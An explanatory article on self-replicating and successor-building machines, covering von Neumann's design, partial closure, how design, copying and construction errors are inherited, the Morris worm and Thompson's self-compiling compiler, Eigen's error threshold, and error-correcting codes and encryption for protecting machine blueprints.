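# Self-replicating machines and inherited errors: how faults pass from robots to the robots they build or design

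## Machines that copy, build or design their successors

A self-replicating machine makes a working copy of itself, which can in turn make copies. Living cells do this, but engineers have achieved it only in part. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in theory what such a machine would have to contain. Self-replication is only one way for machines to produce other machines. A robot can build a different robot from plans that people give it, or it can produce the plans itself, and a computer program can copy, write or train another program. The later machine or program is the *successor* of the earlier one, and a first machine and all its descendants form a *lineage*.

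A welding robot that drifts out of alignment spoils some welds until someone repairs it. If it also builds other welding robots, they might inherit the misalignment and pass it on, along with new faults, or the misalignment might disappear within one generation. The outcome depends mostly on where the fault is, as von Neumann's design illustrates.

### Von Neumann's design

Von Neumann began with a puzzle. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it turns out, and there seems to be a good reason for this: to build something, a machine needs a complete description of the thing plus rules for doing the work. So machines ought to produce only machines simpler than themselves. But organisms produce offspring as complicated as they are, and over the course of evolution their descendants have become much more complicated. Both arguments feel obvious and they contradict each other, as von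 Neumann observed in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). (His colleague Arthur Burks put that book together after von Neumann's death, from his 1949 lectures and an unfinished manuscript.)

Von Neumann designed his self-reproducing machine on paper. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, describes its setting as an endless lake with spare parts floating on the surface: switches, girders, "muscles" that move things, elements that weld or cut, and sensors that recognise a part on contact. The machine floats among them, picks up the parts it needs and joins them together. Its instructions are also made of parts, in a long chain of girders where an extra girder sticking out at a joint means 1 and a bare joint means 0.

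The machine has three working units and one passive one:

- The *constructor*, A, reads a description of any machine X and builds X.
- The copier, B, duplicates any description without interpreting it.
- The controller, C, switches the other two on at the right moments.
- The *description*, written φ(X), is the chain of girders that specifies X.

Suppose the machine holds a chain that describes its own working units, φ(A + B + C). The controller first starts the copier, which uses up the original chain and makes two new ones. It then starts the constructor, which reads one of these chains and builds a second A + B + C, destroying the chain as it goes. Finally, the controller attaches the remaining chain to the new machine and releases them together. The successor can now repeat the process, but the parent no longer has a description. Burks pointed out in a note to von Neumann's text that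 the copier must make three chains if both machines are to remain able to reproduce.

The chain only has to describe A, B and C, not itself, because the machine uses it in two ways. The constructor reads it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. This avoids an infinite regress in which a full description of the machine would need a description of the description, and so on. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the first self-replicators, compares the result to a Lego kit whose manual is also made of Lego, where the kit can read the manual, follow it and copy it.

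Neither half works alone. A constructor with its own description will build one more constructor, but that one arrives with no description and stops there, as Doubrovinski (2026), in *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata*, points out. A copier alone produces endless manuals and no machines. Living cells have both: Lano (2024), in *Mechanical Self-replication*, pairs the constructor with the ribosome, which builds proteins from genetic instructions, and the copier with RNA polymerase. (For the genome that a dividing cell hands on, DNA polymerase is the closer match.)

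Von Neumann had his machine work from a stored description instead of copying its own body directly, mainly for a practical reason. Finding out what state a working part is in means prodding it, and the part may react and set off its neighbours, changing the original during copying. A description stored as a chain of girders can be read without this problem. He also suspected that full self-inspection would lead to logical paradoxes. That suspicion looks too strong, since Taylor's *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* cites later researchers who designed machines that reproduce by inspecting themselves.

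### Which changes reach the successor

The machine may also carry equipment D for useful work, such as a gripper, which the description also covers. If the parent's gripper gets bent, its successor will still be built with a straight one, because the description still specifies a straight gripper. If A, B or C breaks, the parent will usually be unable to reproduce at all, so that fault isn't passed on either.

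Now change one girder in the description instead. The constructor builds whatever the altered text specifies. The copier then duplicates the altered text, and it has no way to object, because it never reads what it copies. The successor ends up with a changed body *and* a changed description, and will hand on both. Taylor writes this as a single step, with D′ for the altered gripper:

A + B + C + D + φ(A + B + C + D′) → A + B + C + D′ + φ(A + B + C + D′)

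The result depends on which passage changed. If it describes A, B or C, the successor probably cannot reproduce. If it describes only D, the successor reproduces as well as its parent did, and later generations keep the new gripper. On this basis, Doubrovinski defines the code of a self-reproducing object as the part whose changes pass to the offspring, and its machine as the part whose changes do not, because each generation rebuilds the machine from the code.

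Most damage to a machine's body does not pass to the machines it builds, but some can. Real tools wear gradually, and a slightly worn constructor might keep working while building slightly defective constructors. Von Neumann considered a simpler case, the change of a single element, which either stops the constructor or has no effect on it.

Von Neumann wanted self-reproducing machines to undergo heritable changes. He proposed that real self-reproduction must include the ability to pass on mutations, which would exclude trivial cases such as the growth of crystals. According to *From Idea to Reality*, he saw reproduction and evolution as a way to get machines complex enough to solve hard scientific and engineering problems. He listed evolution last among his five main questions about automata and made little progress on it, partly because he had no good definition of a machine becoming more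 "efficient". He expected that a random change would most likely be lethal.

### The threshold of complexity

The design also solves the puzzle about machine tools, at least on paper. The copier has a fixed size but can duplicate a description of any length. If a person or an accident adds a description of a new device D to the chain of a plain A + B + C, the machine will build a successor that has D and is therefore more complicated than its parent.

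Von Neumann concluded that there is a critical level of complexity. Machines below it can only make machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can make machines as complex or more so, in a process that can become, in his word, "explosive". By complexity he meant how difficult and involved a machine's tasks can be, but he thought even a crude count of parts would show the effect. He said he had no good estimate of the threshold, but guessed that it lay in the millions of parts for machines built from one or two dozen kinds of simple part.

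This is a conjecture, and it hasn't held up well when read literally. The computer scientist Christopher Langton later built small loops that copy themselves without a general-purpose constructor, in a *cellular automaton*, a grid of squares that change state according to fixed rules. The loops neither run down nor get more complex. A narrower claim still holds: a lineage of machines that can build *other* machines can gain abilities that its founder lacked. Von Neumann's own grid version of the design is much bigger than Langton's loops, with roughly 200,000 squares for the machine and its description, and no one ran even a simplified version on a computer until 1995.

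*Affordable, Rapid Bootstrapping of the Space Industry and Solar System Civilization* (2016) describes a plan for industry in space in which the first machines on site make crude hardware from poor materials. The second generation is therefore worse than the first, but later generations improve.

### Copying, building and designing

In practice, the important difference between these machines is where the plan for the next machine comes from. A machine that copies itself reproduces its own form. One that builds from a given plan follows a description that someone else wrote, so the result needn't resemble the builder. One that designs its successor writes the description itself.

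The physical robots that come closest to copying themselves are a set at Columbia University. *Robotic Budding* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes their identical modules, each with two motorised joints, a battery, a small computer and magnets at both ends. Three modules make a crawler called a "trilobite", and five make a "seal". An operator steers an assembled robot toward loose modules until the magnets catch. Once the robot has gathered enough of them, the new modules fold up into a second body, and a programmed wriggle pulls the two robots apart. The parent keeps all its original modules.

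The experiment worked once for the trilobite and once for the seal. Nobody has tested whether the new robot can make another, so this isn't yet self-replication by the strict definition. A human also makes all the navigation and docking decisions. The modules are very large parts, each with its own motors, battery and computer. Von Neumann warned that if you choose parts that already do most of what you want to explain, you have defined the problem away, and these modules come close to that. The experiment does show that the mechanical steps of collecting, folding and separating can work.

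Robots already help build other robots from a given plan on an industrial scale. The Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant in Liuzhou in September 2026 with a capacity of 10,000 humanoid robots a year, one every ten minutes, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026). The company's slogan is "robots build robots", but the robots at the plant play no part in designing their successors. The humanoids mostly unload pallets, stack boxes and carry material, while other kinds of robot help with final assembly, and every finished robot goes through more than four hours of testing (曹, *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*, 2026). People also work there, and UBTECH has not disclosed how much of the work its robots do on their own (MixNews, *Роботы делают роботов*, 2026).

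The University of Cambridge's "mother robot" is an arm that designs and assembles small moving devices, changing its next designs according to how well the last ones moved.

Unlike these machines, programs can already copy themselves completely. A *quine* is a program that prints its own code. In Tierra, a virtual computer built by the ecologist Thomas Ray, self-copying programs compete for memory and processor time. But *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) points out that such programs copy only their description and rely on the system they run in to turn it into something active. In Taylor's analysis of Tierra, which uses von Neumann's terms, the program carries the copier and perhaps some extra equipment, while the operating system supplies the constructor and most of the controller. A program can therefore fill a computer with copies of itself without being able to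 build the computer it runs on.

### The parts that machines cannot make

Von Neumann's machine floats in an unlimited supply of finished parts. He acknowledged that this assumption threw half the problem out of the window, possibly the more important half, and he also left fuel and energy for later. Simulations still tend to make similar assumptions. Lano's self-replicator, for instance, has essentially unlimited blocks of five types, no gravity, and joints that never break.

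Engineers use *closure* to mean the share of its own components that a system can make. A system with full closure needs only raw materials and energy. *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016) names the RepRap 3D printer as probably the closest machine to this at the time. RepRap's first version could print half of its plastic parts and none of its metal parts or electronics. Freitas (1981) reported that a 1980 NASA summer study proposed a lunar factory that would grow from a 100-ton "seed". The study assumed a closure of about 90 to 96%.

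In *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*, the metallurgist Peter Marinko (2026) thinks that the missing few percent could be the whole problem, because it contains the hardest items to make, which are semiconductors, precision bearings, sensors and insulation. A chip factory uses tens of thousands of specialised inputs, so a machine that makes its own chips must also make all of those inputs, or make the machines that make them. Marinko adds that nearly all wire insulation comes from the petrochemical industry, and that a furnace needs a heat-resistant lining that can only be made with a furnace.

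Some of his worries apply only in space, where there is no water or strong gravity to help separate ore from rock. Readers of his essay replied that some asteroids contain a few percent of organic material, which could help with the insulation. Nobody had a comparable answer for chips, which would be just as much of an obstacle for a self-replicating factory on Earth.

The usual workaround is to accept less than full closure. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (2022) describes a scheme in which machines make the heavy structural parts on site and people send lightweight "vitamin" components, such as computers and lasers. This makes the engineering much easier, but the total mass shipped grows with the number of copies. If a 100-ton factory can make 96% of its own mass, each copy needs 4 tons of supplied parts. Ten doublings produce 1,023 new factories, which need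 about 4,100 tons of supplied parts in total.

Another approach is to do without modern electronics. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, considers it "virtually impossible" to make solid-state electronics on the Moon. According to *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, his group has looked instead at vacuum tubes, which need little more than nickel, tungsten, glass and an alloy called Kovar. In *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods*, Ellery (2020) argues that printing electric motors from basic materials is the key step, because a machine that can print motors and controllers can print most other machines, including another printer. His group has made a motor with some printed parts, but not yet a fully printed one.

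## Three kinds of inherited error

A fault can enter a lineage when someone writes a robot's description, when a machine stores or copies it, or when a constructor builds from it. Suppose the description gives the length of a gripper finger as 80 mm. A *design fault* is a mistake in the description as written. If the job needs a 90 mm finger, every finger built correctly from this description will be too short. A *copying error* is a change in the description during storage or copying, such as 80 becoming 30. A *construction error* is a difference between the finished machine and the description that the constructor read, such as a finger that comes out at 78 mm instead of 80.

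| | Where it enters | Does the successor inherit it? | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying error | Storage or copying of the description | Yes, if it is in the description that the successor receives | Comparing the description with a master copy |
| Construction error | Building | Usually not | Measuring the machine against its description |
| Design fault | Writing the description | Yes, along with every other machine that follows the description | Testing whether the machine does its job |

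The "if" in the first row matters because von Neumann's constructor reads one chain and the successor gets the other. An error in the chain that the constructor reads gives the successor a wrong finger but a correct description, so the fault goes no further. An error in the other chain leaves the successor's own finger correct, so an inspector who only measured the new robot would approve it, and the fault first shows up one generation later.

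Copying errors are also easiest to catch when they happen, because the parent's description then differs from its successor's. The next copier copies "30" as faithfully as it would have copied "80", so later parents and successors will match. After that, only an external reference, such as a master copy kept outside the lineage, will show the difference.

The harm done by one changed symbol depends partly on how the description is written. Freitas and Merkle (2004) point out in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that von Neumann preferred a list of building steps to a drawing of how the pieces fit together. In such a list, a mistake near the beginning can change the whole machine, while one near the end may change only a detail.

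### A bent arm that builds bent arms

Successors usually don't inherit construction errors (see the table). The nanotechnology researcher Chris Phoenix described an exception he called "physical mutation", in which a robot arm with a construction error might build arms that are more likely to have the same error, even though the blueprint hasn't changed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, compared this possibility to prions, misfolded proteins that make other copies of the same protein misfold without any change in the DNA. In his example, a lever arm has a defect that doesn't break it but reliably causes the same defect in every lever arm it helps to make.

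Freitas and Merkle quote both remarks as warnings, and neither remark describes a machine that has done this. The references in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* list Phoenix's as a private message to Freitas in September 2003.

The bent arm is still a construction error under the definition above, because the description is right and the arm is wrong. It just happens to be one that the successor inherits. (Doubrovinski's definition, which counts as code whatever passes its changes to the offspring, would make the shape of the arm part of the code.)

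The difference between Phoenix's "more likely" and Yudkowsky's "reliably" becomes large over many generations. If a bent arm has a 50% chance of producing another bent arm, the chance of ten bent generations in a row is about 0.1%, compared with about 90% if the chance is 99% each time.

A high figure seems hard to reach by accident, because the defect has to be mild enough that the arm keeps working and also has to reappear in the successor's arm. An arm that reaches 2 mm too far will put many parts 2 mm out of place, but there's no obvious reason the new arm should be 2 mm too long. That would happen if the robot used its own arm as a template or ruler. A robot that cut the new arm to a separate gauge wouldn't pass the error on in this way.

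Biology has a clear example of the template case. *Paramecium* is a single-celled organism that swims with about 70 rows of tiny hairs. Beisson and Sonneborn (1965), in *Cytoplasmic Inheritance of the Organization of the Cell Cortex in Paramecium Aurelia*, studied cells with some rows facing backwards. Grafting a small piece of the cell's surface the wrong way round can produce such rows. The cells' descendants swam with a twist and kept the backward rows for hundreds of divisions, with no change in their genes. Marshall (2011), in *Origins of cellular geometry*, explains that the cell builds the base of each new hair at a fixed angle to an existing one, so a backward row grows longer in the backward direction. When the cell divides, each daughter gets half of the row.

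So construction errors can be inherited, at least in cells, but this seems to be the exception even there. According to Marshall, *Stentor*, a relative of *Paramecium*, quickly corrects the vast majority of changes that experimenters make to its structure. Machines would repair themselves this way only if engineers built in the ability. The theoretical biologist Axel Kowald has modelled what happens to machines that build without enough precision.

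### The Morris worm

On November 2, 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell University, released a *worm* onto the early internet. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, Morris wanted the worm to spread widely without being noticed, so he had to keep copies from piling up on the same computer. The worm therefore checked whether a computer already had a copy and normally left it alone if the answer was yes. But Morris worried that programmers would protect their computers by faking a "yes", so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it got that answer.

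One in seven was far too often, because the worm reached the same computers many more times than Morris had expected. If copies of the worm reach a computer 70 times, the rule alone leaves about ten extra copies on it. Morris had also relied on people shutting down their computers every week or two, which would kill any copies on them. But copies built up much faster than shutdowns could clear them, and many machines slowed to a halt or crashed.

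The computer scientist Eugene Spafford describes the rule a little differently in *The Internet Worm Program* (1988), placing the check after a copy has arrived. When two copies detected each other on one computer, one of them, chosen at random, would quit, but a new copy had a 1 in 7 chance of skipping the check and becoming "immortal". His version is probably the better guide to the mechanism because he worked from reverse-engineered code, though both accounts give the same fraction.

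The worm had other faults besides the one-in-seven rule. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, found that copies starting within about 5 to 20 seconds of each other often failed to make contact properly, and some of these became immune to later checks. The check could also time out on a slow computer, so it worked worst on computers already slowed by too many copies. Even a copy selected to quit kept working for a while first. Spafford identified another mistake that could make each copy infect another nearby computer on every pass through its main loop. Nobody seems to have worked out how much of the runaway growth came from the rule and how much from these other faults.

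All of these were design faults that Morris wrote into the program and the worm copied with the rest of its code. The three reverse-engineered versions that Spafford studied matched in all but the most minor details, although he noted that nobody had systematically compared copies from different sites. Checking a copy against Morris's original would not have revealed the faults. A trial on one isolated computer might not have helped much, because a single copy used few resources. To find the fault, Morris would have needed to run many copies on a closed network or better estimate how often they would meet.

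Congress's audit agency, GAO (1989), reported that the worm had infected up to 6,000 of the more than 60,000 computers on the internet. That number is shaky because someone reportedly estimated that the worm had infected 10% of the computers at MIT, then applied that rate to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked users directly thought 1,000 to 3,000 was closer, and put the total losses between $100,000 and $10 million. The cost at individual sites ranged from $200 to more than $53,000, according to the Second Circuit. The worm didn't delete or alter files, and most sites had removed it after two days.

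When Morris saw what the worm was doing, he and a friend sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the worm had clogged the network so badly that the message arrived too late to help.

In this example, "fault" means a fault from Morris's point of view. The worm broke into other people's computers as he intended, and their owners would have objected even if it had made exactly one copy per machine. You can't identify a design fault from the description and the machine alone, because you also need to know what the machine was for, and people can disagree about that.

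### A compiler that compiles itself

A compiler translates the source code people write into code that a computer can run. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) showed that a compiler used to compile its own next version can pass on a fault that appears nowhere in its source code.

If the source code is the description and the compiler is the constructor, this is the same kind of error as the bent arm. The source code is correct, but the compiler is defective and builds successors with the same defect. However, compiled code is also a string of symbols, and if you treat it as the description, anyone who copies the file is faithfully copying a faulty description. Both readings are reasonable, so you need to say what counts as the description before you can classify the error.

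The same mechanism can also pass on harmless information, as the programmer intends. Thompson describes adding a new symbol to a programming language. The programmer writes the symbol's numerical code into the compiler's source once, compiles it, and can then remove the number. Later versions of the compiler still translate the symbol correctly.

Reading the source code won't reveal a fault of this sort, but comparing compilers that people have built independently might.

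### What "programming error" can mean

A line of robots that all turn left when they should turn right could have acquired the error in three ways. A programmer may have typed "left" by mistake. A memory fault may have changed one symbol in an early robot's instructions, which every later robot then received. Or the instructions may be correct, and a faulty compiler may have translated them wrongly. The robots would behave identically in all three cases, but each case needs a different repair.

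Applying a repair to the wrong kind of error can make the error worse, or at least more permanent. Engineers can protect a description with error-correcting codes, which add extra symbols so that a machine can restore damaged ones. These codes are a good defence against the memory fault, but if the programmer typed "left" by mistake, they also preserve that mistake in later generations of robots.

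The same is true of a proposal in Freitas and Merkle to build a *checksum* into the replication program. A checksum is a number calculated from a text, and it almost always changes if the text changes. The robot would calculate it before building and, if it was wrong, would stop construction, mark itself for disposal or destroy itself. This could end a lineage with an altered description before it began. But the engineers calculate the correct checksum from the original text, including any design faults, so a faulty design like that of Morris's worm would pass every time.

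Correcting the description doesn't fix faults caused by the robot's own hardware. If a bent arm does cause a robot to build bent arms, a perfect new description won't straighten them. Someone has to replace the robot's arm with one it didn't build.

### Errors that accumulate

An error can be present in every machine in a lineage without getting worse. If copying is perfect, a design fault in the first machine is exactly the same in the thousandth. The harm can still grow as the machines multiply, as it did in 1988, when the number of worms rose but each worm was no more faulty than the last. In that situation, limiting the number of copies helps, and there is no need to worry that later generations will change.

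Copying errors accumulate unless something removes them. Suppose one copy in a hundred picks up a new error, and none of the errors stops a machine from reproducing. A description will then have about one error on average after 100 generations, and about ten after 1,000. Design faults can build up similarly if each machine writes a new description for its successor, because each rewrite can introduce a new mistake.

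Whether a construction error fades, persists or grows depends on how strongly the parent's defect affects the successor. If there are no new errors, a robot arm that is 2 mm too long might build arms that are 1 mm too long, which then build arms that are 0.5 mm too long, so the defect fades away. If it instead builds arms that are also 2 mm too long, the defect persists without getting worse. If the next arm is 3 mm too long and the one after that 4.5 mm, the lineage will fail before long.

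Cells show at least the two milder outcomes. The backward rows in *Paramecium* lengthened over the first few divisions after a graft and then stayed much the same. Single-celled organisms of this type with too many or too few rows pass the abnormal number to their offspring, but Marshall reports that the average gradually returns to normal over about a hundred generations.

One machine can have both a constant error and a growing one. According to *Trusting Trust*, a page of programmer's notes, Thompson actually built a compiler with a hidden fault and tried it out inside his own organisation. The fault stayed the same from version to version, but his code also had an accidental bug that made the compiler one byte longer each time it compiled itself. A colleague noticed the file growing, investigated, and found the hidden fault.

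## Errors in copying the instructions

A very accurate copier can still make errors in most of the descriptions it copies if they are long enough. The share of copies with errors depends on the chance of miscopying a symbol and the number of symbols in the description.

### How often a copy is perfect

Write u for the chance that the copier gets any one bit wrong, and L for the length of the description in bits. (A bit is a single 0 or 1, like one joint in von Neumann's chain of girders.) Each bit comes out right with probability 1 − u. If errors hit bits independently of each other, all L bits come out right with probability

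F = (1 − u)^L ≈ e^(−uL)

where e is about 2.718. F is the fidelity, the probability of a copy with no error at all. The approximation works whenever u is small. It depends only on the product uL, which is the average number of errors per copy.

A description of a billion bits takes up 125 megabytes. If the chance of miscopying each bit, u, is one in a billion (10⁻⁹), the average copy has one error, and about 37% of copies (e^(−1)) are perfect. If u is 10⁻¹⁵, about one copy in a million is faulty. If u is 10⁻⁶, the average copy has 1,000 errors, and a perfect one essentially never happens.

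Cells reach low error rates in stages. According to *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* (2026), an essay on self-replicating spacecraft, the enzyme that copies DNA gets roughly one letter in 10,000 to 100,000 wrong. Its proofreading lowers this to one in 1 million to 10 million, and a separate repair system lowers it to one in 1 billion to 10 billion. The human genome has about 6.4 billion pairs of letters, so at the worse end of that range each cell division adds about six errors. By the formula above, only about 0.2% of cells would get a perfect copy. Most cells work anyway, because most changes do little harm. L should therefore count only the bits where an error would do harm, and nobody knows what share of a robot's description those bits make up.

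### Eigen's error threshold

A lineage can survive faulty copies if the intact machines reproduce faster than the faulty ones. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how much error a population can tolerate under this condition. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) reduces his argument to two competing types, and a slightly simplified version of its model gives his result.

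Suppose each intact machine makes w₁ copies per generation. A fraction F of these are perfect, so it leaves w₁F intact successors. Each faulty machine makes w₂ copies, and all of them are faulty, because a random error will almost never undo an earlier one. The intact type survives in the long run only if w₁F is greater than w₂. Now write s for w₁/w₂, the reproductive advantage of being intact. The condition becomes:

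sF > 1, so s × e^(−uL) > 1, so uL < ln s, so u < (ln s)/L

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and (ln s)/L is the error threshold. If intact machines reproduce twice as fast as faulty ones, s is 2 and ln s is 0.69. For the billion-bit description, the threshold is then about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. An error rate of 10⁻⁹ is slightly above this, so the intact design will disappear. A rate of 10⁻¹⁵ is about 700,000 times lower than it needs to be.

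A bigger reproductive advantage doesn't help much. Raising s from 2 to 1,000 makes the tolerable error rate only ten times higher. Length has a more direct effect, since doubling L halves the threshold. (The essay on spacecraft describes the required rate as falling exponentially with length, but its own formula, which is the same as this one, makes it a simple proportion.)

Crossing the threshold is usually called "error catastrophe", although the change is gradual. Bull and colleagues explain that the share of intact individuals shrinks to zero as the error rate rises, and that the population can survive without them. The types that replace them reproduce more slowly but lose less from further errors. Extinction is a separate event that happens when even the best type leaves fewer than one successor like itself. If every error is fatal, there are no faulty competitors and so no error threshold,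 but the lineage still dies out if w₁F falls below 1.

This distinction matters for the one machine estimate in *The Error Correction Recursion Problem*, which assumes a probe with 10,000 components and 100 specifications for each, or a million in total. With s set at 2, fewer than about 7 specifications in 10 million can go wrong per generation. The essay justifies the 2 on the grounds that a working probe makes a successor and a broken one makes none. But in that case s is infinite, and the only question is whether probes leave enough working successors. The limit is still correct if each probe makes two successors and then stops working, because the condition for avoiding extinction is then 2F > 1. If each made ten, the limit would be about three times higher.

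Even below the error threshold, a small population can lose its last intact machine by chance, and without an outside master copy it cannot recover that machine's description. Biologists call the repeated loss of the least damaged type Muller's ratchet. A lineage that starts from one machine is most vulnerable to it in the first few generations.

### One line of descent and a whole population

Ellery (2024), in *Self-Replicating Probes Are a Reliable Strategy for ETI* (extraterrestrial intelligence), argues that probes would need accurate copying for only 23 generations to spread through the galaxy. If one copy in a million is faulty, the chance of an error along a single line of 23 copies is about 23 in a million. A growing lineage contains an enormous number of such lines, so the chance of an error in at least one of them is much higher.

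If each machine builds two more per generation and keeps working, the population triples each generation, and one machine becomes 3¹³, or about 1.6 million, after 13 generations. Ellery and Eiben proposed this growth for industry on the Moon in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?* (2019). In *Self-replicating probes are imminent* (2022), Ellery uses 24 generations for the whole galaxy, which gives 3²⁴, or about 282 billion machines. He reports a total of 424 billion because he adds up the populations of all the generations, which counts surviving machines repeatedly.

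The table shows how many of these machines would receive a description with at least one new error, again for a billion bits.

| Error rate per bit | Perfect copies | New faulty copies, 1.6 million machines | New faulty copies, 282 billion machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 37% | about 1 million | about 180 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 99.9% | about 1,600 | about 280 million |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 99.9999% | about 1.6 | about 280,000 |

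These are only the new errors. Faulty machines also pass their errors on. If they reproduce as well as the others, the average number of machines with an error in the bottom row is about 14 in the smaller population and 4.5 million in the larger. The average of 14 is a bit misleading, because there is a 20% chance that the smaller population has no faulty machines and a very small chance that an error in one of the first few copies ends up in a large share of the machines.

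So one-in-a-million odds of a fault are good for one machine but poor for 282 billion. For a 99% chance that the larger population contains no faulty copies, u would have to be about 4 × 10⁻²³. The copier itself does not need to be that accurate, because error-correcting codes can repair most of its mistakes.

### Finding and repairing errors

The simplest method is to keep three copies of the description and take a majority vote on every bit. A bit then comes out wrong only if at least two of the three copies have it wrong. If u is the chance of miscopying a bit, the chance of this is about 3u², because there are three ways to pick the two bad copies. With u at 10⁻⁹, this is 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ per bit, or 3 × 10⁻⁹ for the whole billion-bit description, compared with 63% without voting. A population of 282 billion would still have about 850 new faulty copies. With five copies instead of three, the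 expected number for the entire population drops to about 0.000003.

A machine has to repeat the vote, because errors also build up in storage. *The Error Correction Recursion Problem* estimates that radiation in space flips at least one bit in 10 million per day in ordinary modern chips. Suppose a probe carries three copies of the billion-bit description for 1,000 years. If it votes every day and rewrites all three copies with the result, it will have about 11 wrong bits at the end. If it votes only at the end, it will have about 3.6 million, because by then many bits are wrong in two copies at once.

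Other methods need less space than storing three copies. One is the *parity bit*, an extra bit chosen so that a group of bits contains an even number of 1s. If one bit flips, the number of 1s becomes odd, so the machine can detect the error but not locate it. If two bits flip, the number is even again and the machine misses the error.

Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Bell Labs, found a way to locate the error by using several overlapping parity checks. He was tired of losing whole weekends of computing time when the laboratory's machine detected an error and stopped. His best-known code adds three check bits to every four bits of data and numbers the seven positions from 1 to 7. The check bits sit in positions 1, 2 and 4, and each one makes the number of 1s even in its own group:

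- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

The data 1011 becomes 0110011. If the bit at position 5 flips, the result is 0110111. Checks 1 and 4 then fail while check 2 passes. Since 1 + 4 = 5, the error is at position 5, and the machine flips that bit back.

Adding three check bits to every four bits of data takes 75% more space, compared with 200% for two extra copies, and protects the data nearly as well. A seven-bit block fails only if at least two of its bits are wrong. There are 21 possible pairs, so if each bit has a small chance u of being miscopied, the chance of failure is about 21u². The billion-bit description has 250 million blocks, which makes about 5 failures per billion copies when u is 10⁻⁹. When a block does fail, the repair can add a third error. For example, if positions 5 and 6 both flip,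 checks 1 and 2 fail, and the machine flips position 3, which was correct.

Errors in real memory and transmissions often come in bursts, which Hamming's code handles badly. *Reed-Solomon codes* treat a group of bits as one symbol, so a symbol with eight wrong bits counts as one error. The version that spacecraft commonly use adds 32 check symbols to every 223 data symbols of eight bits each, which takes only 14% more space, and it can repair any 16 wrong symbols in the block of 255. Even if u is as high as 10⁻⁶, a billion-bit description would have an uncorrectable block about once in 10⁵⁵ copies, so something else will go wrong first.

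A machine that detects an error can also discard the copy and try again instead of repairing it. With u at 10⁻⁹, it would need 2.7 tries on average to make a perfect copy. A 32-bit checksum has about 4.3 billion possible values, so a randomly damaged description has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of matching the right one. Making 282 billion good copies this way would also produce about 485 billion bad ones, and about 110 of those would pass the check. A *cryptographic hash* is a longer checksum, typically 256 bits, designed so that nobody can find a second text with the same value. With that many bits, the expected number of accidental matches is practically zero.

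### The codes that Ellery and Eiben propose

Ellery and Eiben want to use such codes to stop their lunar machines from evolving. They suggest keeping perhaps five copies of the description, just as the Space Shuttle carried five computers, and protecting it with several layers of code. Their main example is a spacecraft standard that combines the Reed-Solomon code above with a *convolutional code*, which adds check bits continuously, each calculated from the last several bits of data.

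According to their paper, typical spacecraft communications have an error rate of 10⁻⁶ per bit, space systems can routinely achieve 10⁻⁹, and 10⁻¹⁵ is desirable. They reason that a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per bit, with a limit of a million machines, gives an error rate of 10⁻⁹ "per machine".

The paper's figure of 10⁻⁹ appears to be wrong. Multiplying 10⁻¹⁵ by a million machines gives the chance that one particular bit is wrong in at least one of them. The error rate per machine is 10⁻¹⁵ multiplied by the length of the description. For a billion bits this is 10⁻⁶, a thousand times higher than the paper's figure, and a million machines would then have about one new faulty copy between them. The 10⁻⁹ figure would be correct for a description of a million bits. Elsewhere the paper includes the length in its fidelity formula and notes that the acceptable error rate depends on it, so this seems to be a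 slip. The case for using codes still holds, since more layers would lower the error rate further, but the slip makes 10⁻¹⁵ look safer than it is.

Storing the extra bits may be harder than doing the arithmetic. The convolutional code doubles the length and the Reed-Solomon code adds another 14%, so five protected copies of a billion-bit description come to about 11 billion bits. On Earth this fits on a cheap memory card. But Ellery and Eiben's machine has to make its own memory from lunar materials, and they plan to store each bit in a small magnetic ring with wires threaded through it, so the machine would need about 11 billion rings. They also want the decoder to be simple enough for the machine to print, and suggest a circuit of 514 artificial neurons for the convolutional code.

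### Scrambling a damaged description

In its 2000 safety guidelines, the Foresight Institute, which promotes nanotechnology, recommended that a self-replicating device that carries its own plans should encrypt them "such that any replication error will randomize its blueprint". The encryption is meant to make a damaged description useless, whereas an error-correcting code tries to restore it.

Without encryption, changing one bit in the instructions changes one detail of the machine, such as the length of a gripper finger, and the machine may still work. With the right kind of encryption, every bit of the decrypted text depends on every bit of the encrypted text, so one wrong encrypted bit changes about half the decrypted bits at random and the constructor gets nonsense. Freitas and Merkle also want small changes in a design to produce machines that reliably don't work. Encryption would guarantee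 this without requiring a fragile design.

Encrypting the instructions fits von Neumann's design well, because the copier can duplicate the encrypted text without reading it and only the constructor needs the key. A successor that receives a damaged copy will itself be normal, but it won't be able to build anything from the scrambled description, so the error isn't passed on after one generation.

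However, most ordinary encryption doesn't scramble the whole text when one bit is wrong. In some common methods, a wrong bit in the encrypted text produces exactly one wrong bit in the decrypted text, just as it would without encryption. Others scramble only the 128-bit block that contains the error and perhaps change one bit of the next block. The billion-bit description has about 7.8 million such blocks, so nearly all of it would decrypt correctly. The guideline doesn't specify a method, so an engineer would have to choose one that mixes the whole text, or attach a cryptographic hash and have the machine build only if the hash matches.

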